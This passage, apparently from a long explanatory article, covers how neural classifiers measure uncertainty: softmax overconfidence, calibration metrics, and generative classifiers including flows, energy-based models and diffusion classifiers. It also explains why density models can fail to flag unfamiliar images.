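# Classifiers that know when not to answer: generative, evidential and Bayesian uncertainty

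## Classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or scans into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. The network returns one probability per class for each input, and users commonly read the largest as its confidence. This is often good enough for inputs that resemble the training examples, but it can be badly wrong for inputs that resemble none of them, and the network still names a class. Researchers have looked for ways to attach a measure of ignorance to each answer, so that a classifier can decline to answer and leave the case to, for example, a doctor or a car's other sensors.

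### What softmax computes

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the K logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities are positive, sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of −98 and −100. If a very low logit meant that a class fits the input badly, neither class would fit in the second case, but softmax would still give 88% to the less bad one. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption, under which every input must be assigned to some class because there is no output for "none of the above".

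Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, describe a network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes and gave two photographs top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly, but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which summarizes their overall level, was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second, a difference that softmax had removed. One pair of photographs shows only that softmax can hide such a difference. Standard training also gives no guarantee about the overall level of the logits, because the training loss depends on them only through softmax.

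One option is to stop making the classes compete. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detection methods on plant diseases, replaces softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be low at once. But the outputs won't necessarily be low for inputs far from the training examples, because those examples don't determine what the outputs should be there.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this behavior occurs in a very common type of network. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is scaled up by an ever larger factor,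 it eventually stays in one region. Each logit then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. The proof holds for almost every direction and requires only that no two classes have the same linear part.

It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, and the effect is milder on real images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. Its top probability averaged 0.949 on test photographs of the same kind. On photographs of house numbers it fell only to 0.800, which was far too high because every answer was wrong. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a suitably built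 extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

### Two ways to reach a class probability

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the input x, and nothing about how common the input is. Softmax networks normally work this way. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how each class produces its inputs, together with p(y), how common each class is. It then obtains the class probabilities by Bayes' rule:

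p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes

The denominator p(x) is the density of the input. Within one model, it measures how common inputs near x are. It gives a probability only when integrated over a region, and its value depends on the units, so recording a length x in millimetres instead of centimetres divides every density by ten. A discriminative classifier never computes p(x).

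That omission is reasonable because modelling the inputs takes a great deal of data when they have many dimensions, and the effort is wasteful if one only wants to choose a class, as Christopher Bishop points out in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. One of the book's figures shows a class whose density has an extra hump that does not affect the class probabilities, because the other class is practically absent there.

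A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with the left-hand class centred at −2 and the right-hand class at +2. At any input x, the right-hand density divided by the left-hand density is exp(4x), so Bayes' rule gives the right-hand class a probability of 1/(1+exp(−4x)).

| Input x | Probability of the right-hand class | Density p(x) |
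|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 10 | indistinguishable from 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A perfectly trained discriminative classifier reproduces the middle column but cannot produce the last one. It is more confident at 10 than at 2, although inputs near 10 are about 80 trillion times rarer than inputs near 2.

### Noise and ignorance

At x = 0 the two classes are equally likely, so even someone who knew both distributions perfectly would have to guess. More training data would only confirm the probability of 0.5. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or class overlap. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that it is irreducible only for a given description of the input. A second measurement of each object might separate classes that x alone cannot.

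At x = 10 the formula gives near-certainty, which is right if both classes are normal that far out, but no realistic training set can check this. Suppose that one left-hand input in a million comes from a much wider normal distribution, with the same centre but standard deviation 4. A thousand training points would almost certainly include none of these inputs, and the probabilities at 0 and 2 would hardly move. But at x = 10 the left-hand class would be about 200,000 times more likely than the right-hand one. The two models fit the training data about equally well, yet give opposite and nearly certain answers there. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge and more training data could remove it.

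In that definition, "more training data" has to include data collected somewhere new. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one place while a hidden bit decides the label in another. More data from the first place never reveals the bit, but a single noise-free label from the second does. Young also shows that when training inputs occasionally land in the second place, the number of samples needed grows as one over the chance of landing there. For the points on the line, the chance of an input between 9.5 and 10.5 is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it would take some 60 trillion samples to see the first. In practice, the remedy is to collect data somewhere else.

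Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each of which gives full probability to a different answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain possible.

Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, states that probabilistic classifiers do not distinguish class overlap from distance to the data. On the line, the class probability does differ between x = 0 and x = 10, but misleadingly, since it indicates doubt at x = 0, where there is plenty of data, and no doubt at x = 10, where there is none.

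### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, whatever its position. If a third class appeared on the line, centred at +2, its members would be OOD, but no score calculated from x could identify any one of them. Distribution shift is the broader term for a change between training and use in the inputs, the classes or the relation between them.

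Corrupted inputs belong to the training classes but have been altered by, for example, blur, sensor noise or a tilted camera. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit was enough to make a network predict a different digit with high confidence.

Some unfamiliar inputs are undamaged but come from a different source than the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then ran it on tweets and blogs. The network gave its top label an average probability of 81% on the tweets and 93% on the blogs.

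When an input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this case by training a classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and giving it messages from the other five. Blurred digits and tweets are different, because a classifier may still label them correctly, and refusing them all would discard good answers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes how early methods usually dealt with new classes. They rejected inputs whose top softmax probability was low, on the assumption that unknown classes would produce low values. Unknown classes vary so widely that this assumption is not guaranteed to hold for all of them.

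### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Whether a confidence is any good depends on the use one wants to make of it, and the standard measures test different uses.

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Guo and colleagues found that a small, old-fashioned network was well calibrated on the 100-class photographs, while a more accurate one with 110 layers was markedly overconfident. The fix they favoured, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting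 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged.

Calibration is defined over a population of inputs, and the repair does little outside that population. In the one-dimensional example, halving the logits still leaves a probability at x = 10 that differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Without the halving, the formula is perfectly calibrated for inputs from the two classes. Its near-certainty at x = 10 does not hurt its calibration, because such inputs almost never occur.

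The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the first class is the true one, and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if the second is. Unlike calibration, the score depends on how well the classifier tells inputs apart. A classifier that gives both classes 0.5 everywhere on the line is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score is 0.5. The correct formula is also perfectly calibrated, but its average score is about 0.034.

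AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks inputs by uncertainty. It is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD (or wrongly classified) input as more uncertain than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two normal inputs have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two OOD inputs have 0.2 and 0.4, three of the four pairs of a normal and an OOD input are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

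A confidence score can rank predictions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, five of them right with confidence 0.99 and five wrong with confidence 0.95. Every error ranks below every correct answer, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 1, but average confidence is 0.97 while accuracy is only 0.5. A user who trusts anything above 0.9 accepts all five errors, but could avoid them with enough labelled cases to set the cut-off at 0.97.

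Hendrycks and Gimpel found much the same in a network trained on handwritten digits. Images of random noise received an average top probability of 83% with one type of noise and 91% with another, far too high for images that contain no digit. Top probability still separated the noise from real digits with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.90 respectively, because real digits usually received even higher values. The separation was weaker for subtler changes, with AUROCs of 0.80 for the tweets, 0.75 for the unseen newsgroups and 0.61 for the blogs, which is not far above guessing.

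These results are a reason not to generalize too far from the one-dimensional example, where top probability would rank an input at 10 as more certain than practically every normal input, an AUROC of nearly 0. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that such low-dimensional pictures mislead. On common image benchmarks they report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for plain softmax confidence, and gains of typically only 0.01 to 0.05 from methods designed to capture uncertainty. Their explanation is that a deep network filters its input for the features that separate its own classes. An unfamiliar image tends to activate those features weakly or in odd combinations, so it lands near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low. They find that softmax fails more often because unfamiliar images share final-layer features with familiar ones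 than because of extrapolation, as at x = 10. Softmax confidence is therefore a respectable baseline that any replacement has to beat. But low confidence on unfamiliar images is only a tendency of trained networks, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues shows that nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

### Refusing to answer

The idea of a classifier that declines to answer is older than deep learning. C. K. Chow's 1970 reject option withholds an answer when the largest class probability is too low. With a threshold of 0.9, it rejects inputs on the line between about −0.55 and 0.55 but still answers at 10.

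*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) covers the opposite case by modelling the density of the training inputs and refusing any input whose density is too low. Bishop wanted to show that a network could be relied on in routine industrial use, where novel inputs are an important source of error, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that a classifier probably saw too few examples in a sparse region to make a reliable decision there. On the line, a density threshold of 0.001 refuses everything beyond about 5.25 on either side, including roughly one normal input in 1,700. It accepts x = 0, so a careful system would apply both rules. The true density is known on the line, but for photographs a model has to learn it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that learned densities were higher for house numbers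 than for the animals and vehicles in the training set.

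## Classifying by modelling how each class produces its inputs

A careful system refuses both ambiguous and rare inputs, so it needs a class probability to detect the first and a density to detect the second. A generative classifier gets both from one model. The main difficulty is modelling p(x|y), which takes a one-line formula when the inputs are points on a line but is much harder when they are photographs.

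### One Gaussian per class

The simplest version is Gaussian discriminant analysis. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace the general idea back to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Training consists of computing the mean μ_y of each class's examples and their covariance matrix Σ_y, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The log density of a new input is then

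log p(x|y) = −½ (x − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (x − μ_y) − ½ log det Σ_y − constant

The first term is half the squared distance from the input to the class mean, measured in units of the class's own spread. If all classes share one covariance matrix, the quadratic terms in x are the same for every class and cancel in Bayes' rule. This leaves a linear function of x for each class, followed by softmax, which is the form of a neural classifier's last layer. The two classes on the line have this form, with logits that differ by 4x.

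A prediction requires computing one distance per class, and the same computation also gives the input's density. The method's weakness is its assumption that each class is Gaussian. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the CIFAR-10 format, consists of 3,072 numbers, so each covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries to estimate. Even with perfect estimates, a single Gaussian centred on the average cat image poorly describes cats in all their positions. A later section covers fitting the Gaussians to a trained network's features instead of to pixels. Deep generative classifiers still model pixels but use a neural network instead of a Gaussian.

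### One autoencoder per class

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In such a model, a short list of hidden numbers, the code z, determines the image up to some noise, and a network called the decoder turns z into an image G(z). Computing the exact density p(x|y) requires averaging over all possible codes, which is intractable, so the model uses a lower bound on log p(x|y).

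A second network, the encoder, normally guesses which code produced an image. Schott and colleagues used it only in training, because an attacker can fool an encoder like any other network. For a new image they search for the best code directly, once per digit:

bound for class y = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty for unusual z ] + constant

In effect, the program redraws the image as each digit from 0 to 9 and picks the digit that gives the best copy from a plausible code. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one, so a single prediction requires 80,000 codes and 500 steps. It was 99.0% accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, but only 54% accurate on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment.

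The leftover signal is the bound itself, since an image that resembles no digit should have a low bound for all ten. Bayes' rule throws this away, because it compares the classes only with each other. Schott and colleagues put it back by adding a small constant η to each class's term before dividing:

p(y|x) = (exp(α·bound_y) + η) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

Here α is a learned scale, and η is a constant that someone has to choose. On the line, adding η = 0.0001 to each class's share of the density lowers the probability at x = 2 only from 0.9997 to 0.9992, but at x = 10 it lowers the probability from nearly 1 to 0.5.

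### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow gives an exact density instead of a bound. It is a network f that also runs backwards, so each image x corresponds to exactly one vector f(x) of the same length. A common building block copies half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The copied half is still there in the output, so one can recompute the scale and shift and undo the step. Each class has its own Gaussian in the output space, and the density of an image is

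log p(x|y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y) + log |det J(x)|

N is the Gaussian density, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant of J measures how much the network stretches space around x. It is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the classifier chooses the label by applying Gaussian discriminant analysis to f(x). One pass through the network is enough to score every class and compute p(x).

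This arrangement predicts labels poorly, although it looks ideal. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained such a flow and got 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but 56.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Why a good density model can classify badly

The explanation that Fetaya and colleagues give is easiest to follow in terms of compression. A model that gives an image probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits. The flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained needed 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, which for 3,072 numbers comes to about 10,600 bits per image. A label with ten equally common values carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The training loss splits accordingly:

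−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that gives every class a probability of one tenth loses 3.32 bits in the second term, or 0.03% of the total. The original, larger version of the same flow reached 3.35 bits per dimension. That improvement saves about 340 bits per image, a hundred times what perfect knowledge of the label would save. Training therefore mostly improves the model's fit to the pixels and hardly improves its classification. Confident mistakes add to the problem because the loss from them has no upper limit, and the model can easily avoid that loss by giving vague class probabilities.

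The same arithmetic makes the labels sensitive to small modelling errors. A model gives the right class a probability of 99.999% when the image is only about 20 bits more probable under that class than under each of the other nine, so an error of 20 bits in 10,600 can erase that lead. Errors that affect all classes equally cancel, but errors that differ between classes do not, as when a model is slightly worse at modelling the water behind ships than the sky behind aircraft.

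It also limits what we can learn from the density. Fetaya and colleagues compared the density of each test image under its correct label with its density under the most probable incorrect label. The difference was much smaller than the usual variation in density between images, so a wrongly labelled image does not have an unusually low density, even in a model that classifies well.

To check that detail unrelated to the class was the cause, they replaced the black backgrounds of the MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 pictures. The digits are just as easy to tell apart, but the images are much harder to model. A flow trained with extra weight on the labels still classified 98% of the images correctly, but encoding them took 4.58 bits per dimension, up from 1.10. On plain digits, the model had given low density to blends of two images from different classes. With the new backgrounds it no longer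 did, like the CIFAR-10 model.

### What better labels cost

One remedy is to give the label more weight in the loss. Fetaya and colleagues divided the density part of the loss by the number of dimensions and added the ordinary classification loss at full strength. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.8% to 83.2%, but the density fit worsened from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension, an increase of about 215 bits per image. Reserving a few dimensions of f(x) for the class gave slightly better results, with 84.0% accuracy and 3.53 bits per dimension.

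Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derive a similar trade-off from a general principle. The information bottleneck asks for a representation that keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. An invertible network keeps everything, which makes the first quantity infinite. They therefore add a tiny amount of noise to each image, so that the network can lose a little information by amplifying the noise. The loss becomes

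L = L_X − β L_Y

where L_X is the negative log density of the noisy image and L_Y is the average log probability of the correct class. With β = 1 this reduces to ordinary class-conditional training, which pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but pushes it away from no other. The centres then tend to collapse together. A larger β supplies the push.

With β equal to the number of dimensions, the paper's preferred setting, the classification error on CIFAR-10 was 10.27%, against 61.75% for the plain flow. The density fit worsened from 4.81 to 5.25 bits per dimension, or by about 1,350 bits per image. A standard residual network (ResNet) with the same number of parameters and no density model had an error of 6.51%, so the flow was still the less accurate classifier.

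### Giving a density to an ordinary classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the other end, with a network that already classifies well. They store the density in the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. If s_y(x) is the logit of class y, then

log p(x, y) = s_y(x) − log Z

log p(x) = log Σ exp(s_k(x)) − log Z

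Z is the constant that makes the densities integrate to one. Computing it is infeasible for images, but it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves the usual softmax. Classifying an image therefore takes one pass through the network, as in any classifier. The logarithm of the summed exponentials can rank images by density, but it can't give the density values without Z.

The extra computation comes in training. The usual classification loss trains p(y|x). To train p(x) as well, the log-sum has to be raised on real images and lowered on images to which the model currently assigns high probability. To produce those high-probability images, the program starts from random noise or a stored image and repeatedly changes it to raise the log-sum, adding a little noise each time. Each training iteration needs 20 of these steps, and each step takes about as much computation as a full iteration of ordinary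 training. The runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with different settings.

The resulting joint energy model reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Most of that gap comes from removing batch normalization, a common training aid, rather than from modelling the density. Without batch normalization, the plain classifier gets 93.6%. When they trained the network on p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. The bits argument would predict this drop, though they attribute the failure of similar earlier models to a separate unknown constant for each class, which no longer cancels.

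Papers differ on whether joint energy models are generative classifiers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats them as generative, while Ardizzone and colleagues class them as hybrids.

### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image with random noise and asks the network to predict the noise, given the noisy image and a label or caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turn a trained model into a classifier without further training. The idea is that the right label should help the network predict the noise. For an image x, the procedure is:

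1. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and a random noise pattern ε.
2. Mix them into the image: x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where a_t shrinks as t grows.
3. For every candidate label c, let the network predict the noise from x_t and c, and record the squared difference from ε.
4. Repeat with new noise levels and patterns, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average error E_c.

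If all classes are equally common, the probability of label c is exp(−E_c) divided by the sum of exp(−E_k) over all labels k. This is Bayes' rule with −E_c in place of log p(x|c). The substitution is reasonable because a suitably weighted sum of the errors gives a lower bound on the log density. Li and colleagues weight all noise levels equally, as in training, so their average only approximates that bound.

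Using the same noise for every label in step 3 makes the comparison between labels more precise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely from one noise pattern to the next, but the difference in error between the labels "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. Sharing the noise doesn't steady the level of the error, which can measure how familiar the image is, so estimating that level to the same precision takes many more samples.

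The procedure is slow because the network must run once for every combination of label and noise sample. To save time, the program drops unpromising labels early. On a set of pet photographs, it tries each breed 25 times, keeps the best five and tries those another 225 times, which takes 18 seconds per image on one graphics card. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one image takes about 1,000 seconds even with this shortcut.

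Diffusion models can classify images with respectable accuracy. One trained only on ImageNet classified 77.5% of ImageNet test images correctly at low resolution and 79.1% at higher resolution. A 101-layer ResNet got 77.7%, and the best discriminative model compared got 81.2%. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model not trained specifically on these classes, reached 61.4% when given the class names as captions, against 76.8% for OpenCLIP, a strong discriminative model that also works from class names.

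Diffusion models also train on p(x|y) alone, so the bits argument ought to apply to them too. These two probably do better partly because they work on compressed images, which lack much of the fine detail that uses up the bits. The weighting of the noise levels also helps. When Li and colleagues scored labels with the proper bound instead, accuracy at low resolution fell from 77.5% to 71.6%. That is still far better than the flows did on an easier task, so the weighting can't be the only reason. The argument shows that training gives little reward for getting the label right, but a large enough model may learn from even a small reward.

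### Calibration on familiar data

One might expect a model that learns the whole distribution of each class to give trustworthy class probabilities. Ardizzone and colleagues expected this and found the opposite for plain generative training. Their results on CIFAR-10 test images were:

| Model | Classification error | Bits per dimension | Expected calibration error | Largest error in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
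| Plain class-conditional flow | 61.75% | 4.81 | 4.17% | 30.58% |
| The same with fixed class centres | 40.04% | 4.83 | 7.13% | 70.63% |
| Information-bottleneck flow | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.54% | 3.25% |
| ResNet | 6.51% | none | 0.76% | 29.29% |

They suspect that the plain flows' predictions are too noisy for any benefit to show. The information-bottleneck flow is the best calibrated, but its average calibration error is only slightly lower than the ResNet's. Its lead is much larger in the worst bin, which may hold few predictions. All the averages look low because the measurement seems to include every class probability, not just the largest, and most of these are correctly close to zero. The averages are therefore not comparable with figures from other papers.

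Grathwohl and colleagues found the joint energy model almost perfectly calibrated on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 72.2% accuracy. The same network with ordinary training reached 74.2% but was highly overconfident. Both were well calibrated on CIFAR-10. A tougher comparison would be with the ordinary network after temperature scaling, which does not change the training.

The digit model of Schott and colleagues is instead underconfident on familiar inputs, because of its protection against far-away ones. They chose η so that the median confidence on test images was 0.9. Half of the confidences are then at most 0.9, so the average cannot exceed 0.95, although 99% of the answers are right.

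There is little reason to expect diffusion models to be calibrated without further adjustment, since equal weighting changes the scale of the errors and therefore how sharp the probabilities are. Results on text support this. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports very poor expected calibration errors for the raw scores, typically 0.4 to 0.7, and treats a separate calibration step as essential. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a filter for unsafe text that also scores each class by how well it generates the input. Its average calibration error was the lowest among the filters compared, but at 0.0875, or almost nine percentage points, it is still not well calibrated. Several more conventional filters made more mistakes with over 90% confidence.

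### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, generative classifiers could beat ordinary discriminative ones on familiar data in some settings. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained both kinds from scratch on five datasets. Diffusion classifiers were more accurate than standard training on photographs of birds (96.8% against 88.8%), tissue slides (98.3% against 95.2%) and satellite images (62.8% against 51.1%), but slightly less accurate at recognizing hair colour (91.2% against 92.4%). Training both from scratch makes the comparison fair, but it favours the diffusion classifiers, because in practice discriminative classifiers usually start from a network already trained on far more data. A later section covers accuracy under shift, the paper's main subject.

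For the fifth dataset, online comments, they used a language model that predicts each word from the preceding ones. They replaced the start-of-text marker with a marker for the class. The log probabilities of the words then add up to exactly log p(x|y), so scoring each class takes one pass and no averaging over noise. Accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier.

With a similar change of model, image classification needs much less computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses a visual autoregressive model, which builds up an image from coarse to fine. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it came within 1% of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation. *Noise Matters* (2025) keeps the diffusion model but learns a good noise pattern from a few labelled examples. Including training, this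 took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random patterns on ImageNet, and accuracy was 3.19% higher.

None of this stops the computation from growing with the number of classes. *BiGain* (2026) still describes linear growth and still relies on the 2023 technique of dropping labels early. These models feed the label into the network, so each label needs its own run. Flows and joint energy models use the label only at the last step and need one run for all classes, but on present evidence this comes with a weaker density model or difficult training.

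## Whether low density marks an unfamiliar input

A classifier can identify and refuse unfamiliar inputs by setting a threshold on density if two assumptions hold: a generative model learns the density of its training data, and unfamiliar inputs have low density under that model. This rule works for points on a line but fails badly on photographs, and researchers disagree about which assumption is wrong.

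### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one collection of images, then scored other images of the same size. The scores below are in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher density. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | One flat shade | Random pixels |
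|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) | 0.59 | 15.77 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) | 0.34 | 8.69 |

The gap in the first row is 1.07 bits for each of 3,072 numbers, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of house-number scores lies to one side, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 when low density is used to detect house numbers. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.917, but random pixels would then count as the most familiar images.

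The effect runs in only one direction. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, as it should, and a flow trained on digits gives clothes a lower density than digits. The effect also appears in flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, which give house numbers a higher density than their own training images. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

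House-number images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian part of the flow's log density and clearly higher on the part that measures how much the flow stretches space. To test whether stretching caused their higher overall density, the team trained a flow that stretches space equally for every image. House numbers still received higher density. They also had higher density throughout training, and averaging five flows made almost no difference (a later section covers ensembles).

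### Why simple images score highly

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by low-level statistics. If two collections have the same average image, the difference between their average log densities is roughly

½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

where H holds the second derivatives of the log density at the average image, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the unfamiliar and the training images. For the constant-stretching flow, this expression favours the collection with less variance, whatever the network's weights. House numbers have about the same average image as CIFAR-10 and less variance in every colour channel, so they "sit inside" it. The approximation is crude, but it makes a prediction that the team could check: pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's density. It did, for both collections.

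Serrà and colleagues attribute the effect to the simplicity of the images. They averaged images of random noise over increasingly large blocks of pixels, then enlarged them back to full size. The density under a CIFAR-10 model rose as the blocks grew, although none of these images resembles a CIFAR-10 photograph. Across their image collections, the correlation between an image's log density and its compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would therefore detect unfamiliar images about as well as the density does.

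Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a general reason. For inputs from any source Q,

average of −log p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ model)

The entropy H(Q) is the lowest average negative log-density that any model could achieve on Q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount added because this model does not match Q. The density reflects the sum of the two, but only the divergence has to do with unfamiliarity.

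The 2018 figures allow a rough split between the entropy of the house numbers and the penalty for their unfamiliarity. A flow trained on house numbers uses 2.06 bits per dimension to encode them, so their entropy is at most 2.06 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 flow uses 2.39, so the penalty is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This penalty is large, but the difference in complexity between the two collections is larger and hides it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers only. A standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1.

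On this account, even a perfect model could give unfamiliar inputs a high density. Zhang and colleagues, whose objection Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss, reply that images of house numbers and photographs of animals do not overlap, so a perfect model of the animals would give house numbers zero density, and the high measured values must come from a poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this may be part of the problem. Even slight noise would make the two distributions overlap, but a perfect model would still give house numbers an extremely small density. For this pair of collections, the premise that the model has learned the density also looks doubtful.

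A poorly fitted model can easily assign its highest density to a region where data are rare. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to data that are rare at its centre. For the two classes on the line, the best single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 5, so its density is 0.18 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 2, while the true values are 0.054 and 0.20. More training does not reliably help. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better.

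The failure seems to depend on the kind of data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) applied a plain density threshold to 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its mean AUROC was 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods compared. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations than those between neighbouring pixels. One dataset had an AUROC below 0.5, but they did not count it as a paradoxical failure because their definition requires most other detectors to do clearly better. They also chose every method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which inflates all the scores. Still, a density threshold is a reasonable first choice for a table of measurements.

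### Where typical samples lie

A high density does not mean that a model often produces such inputs. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The log density at a point z is

log p(z) = −½‖z‖² − constant

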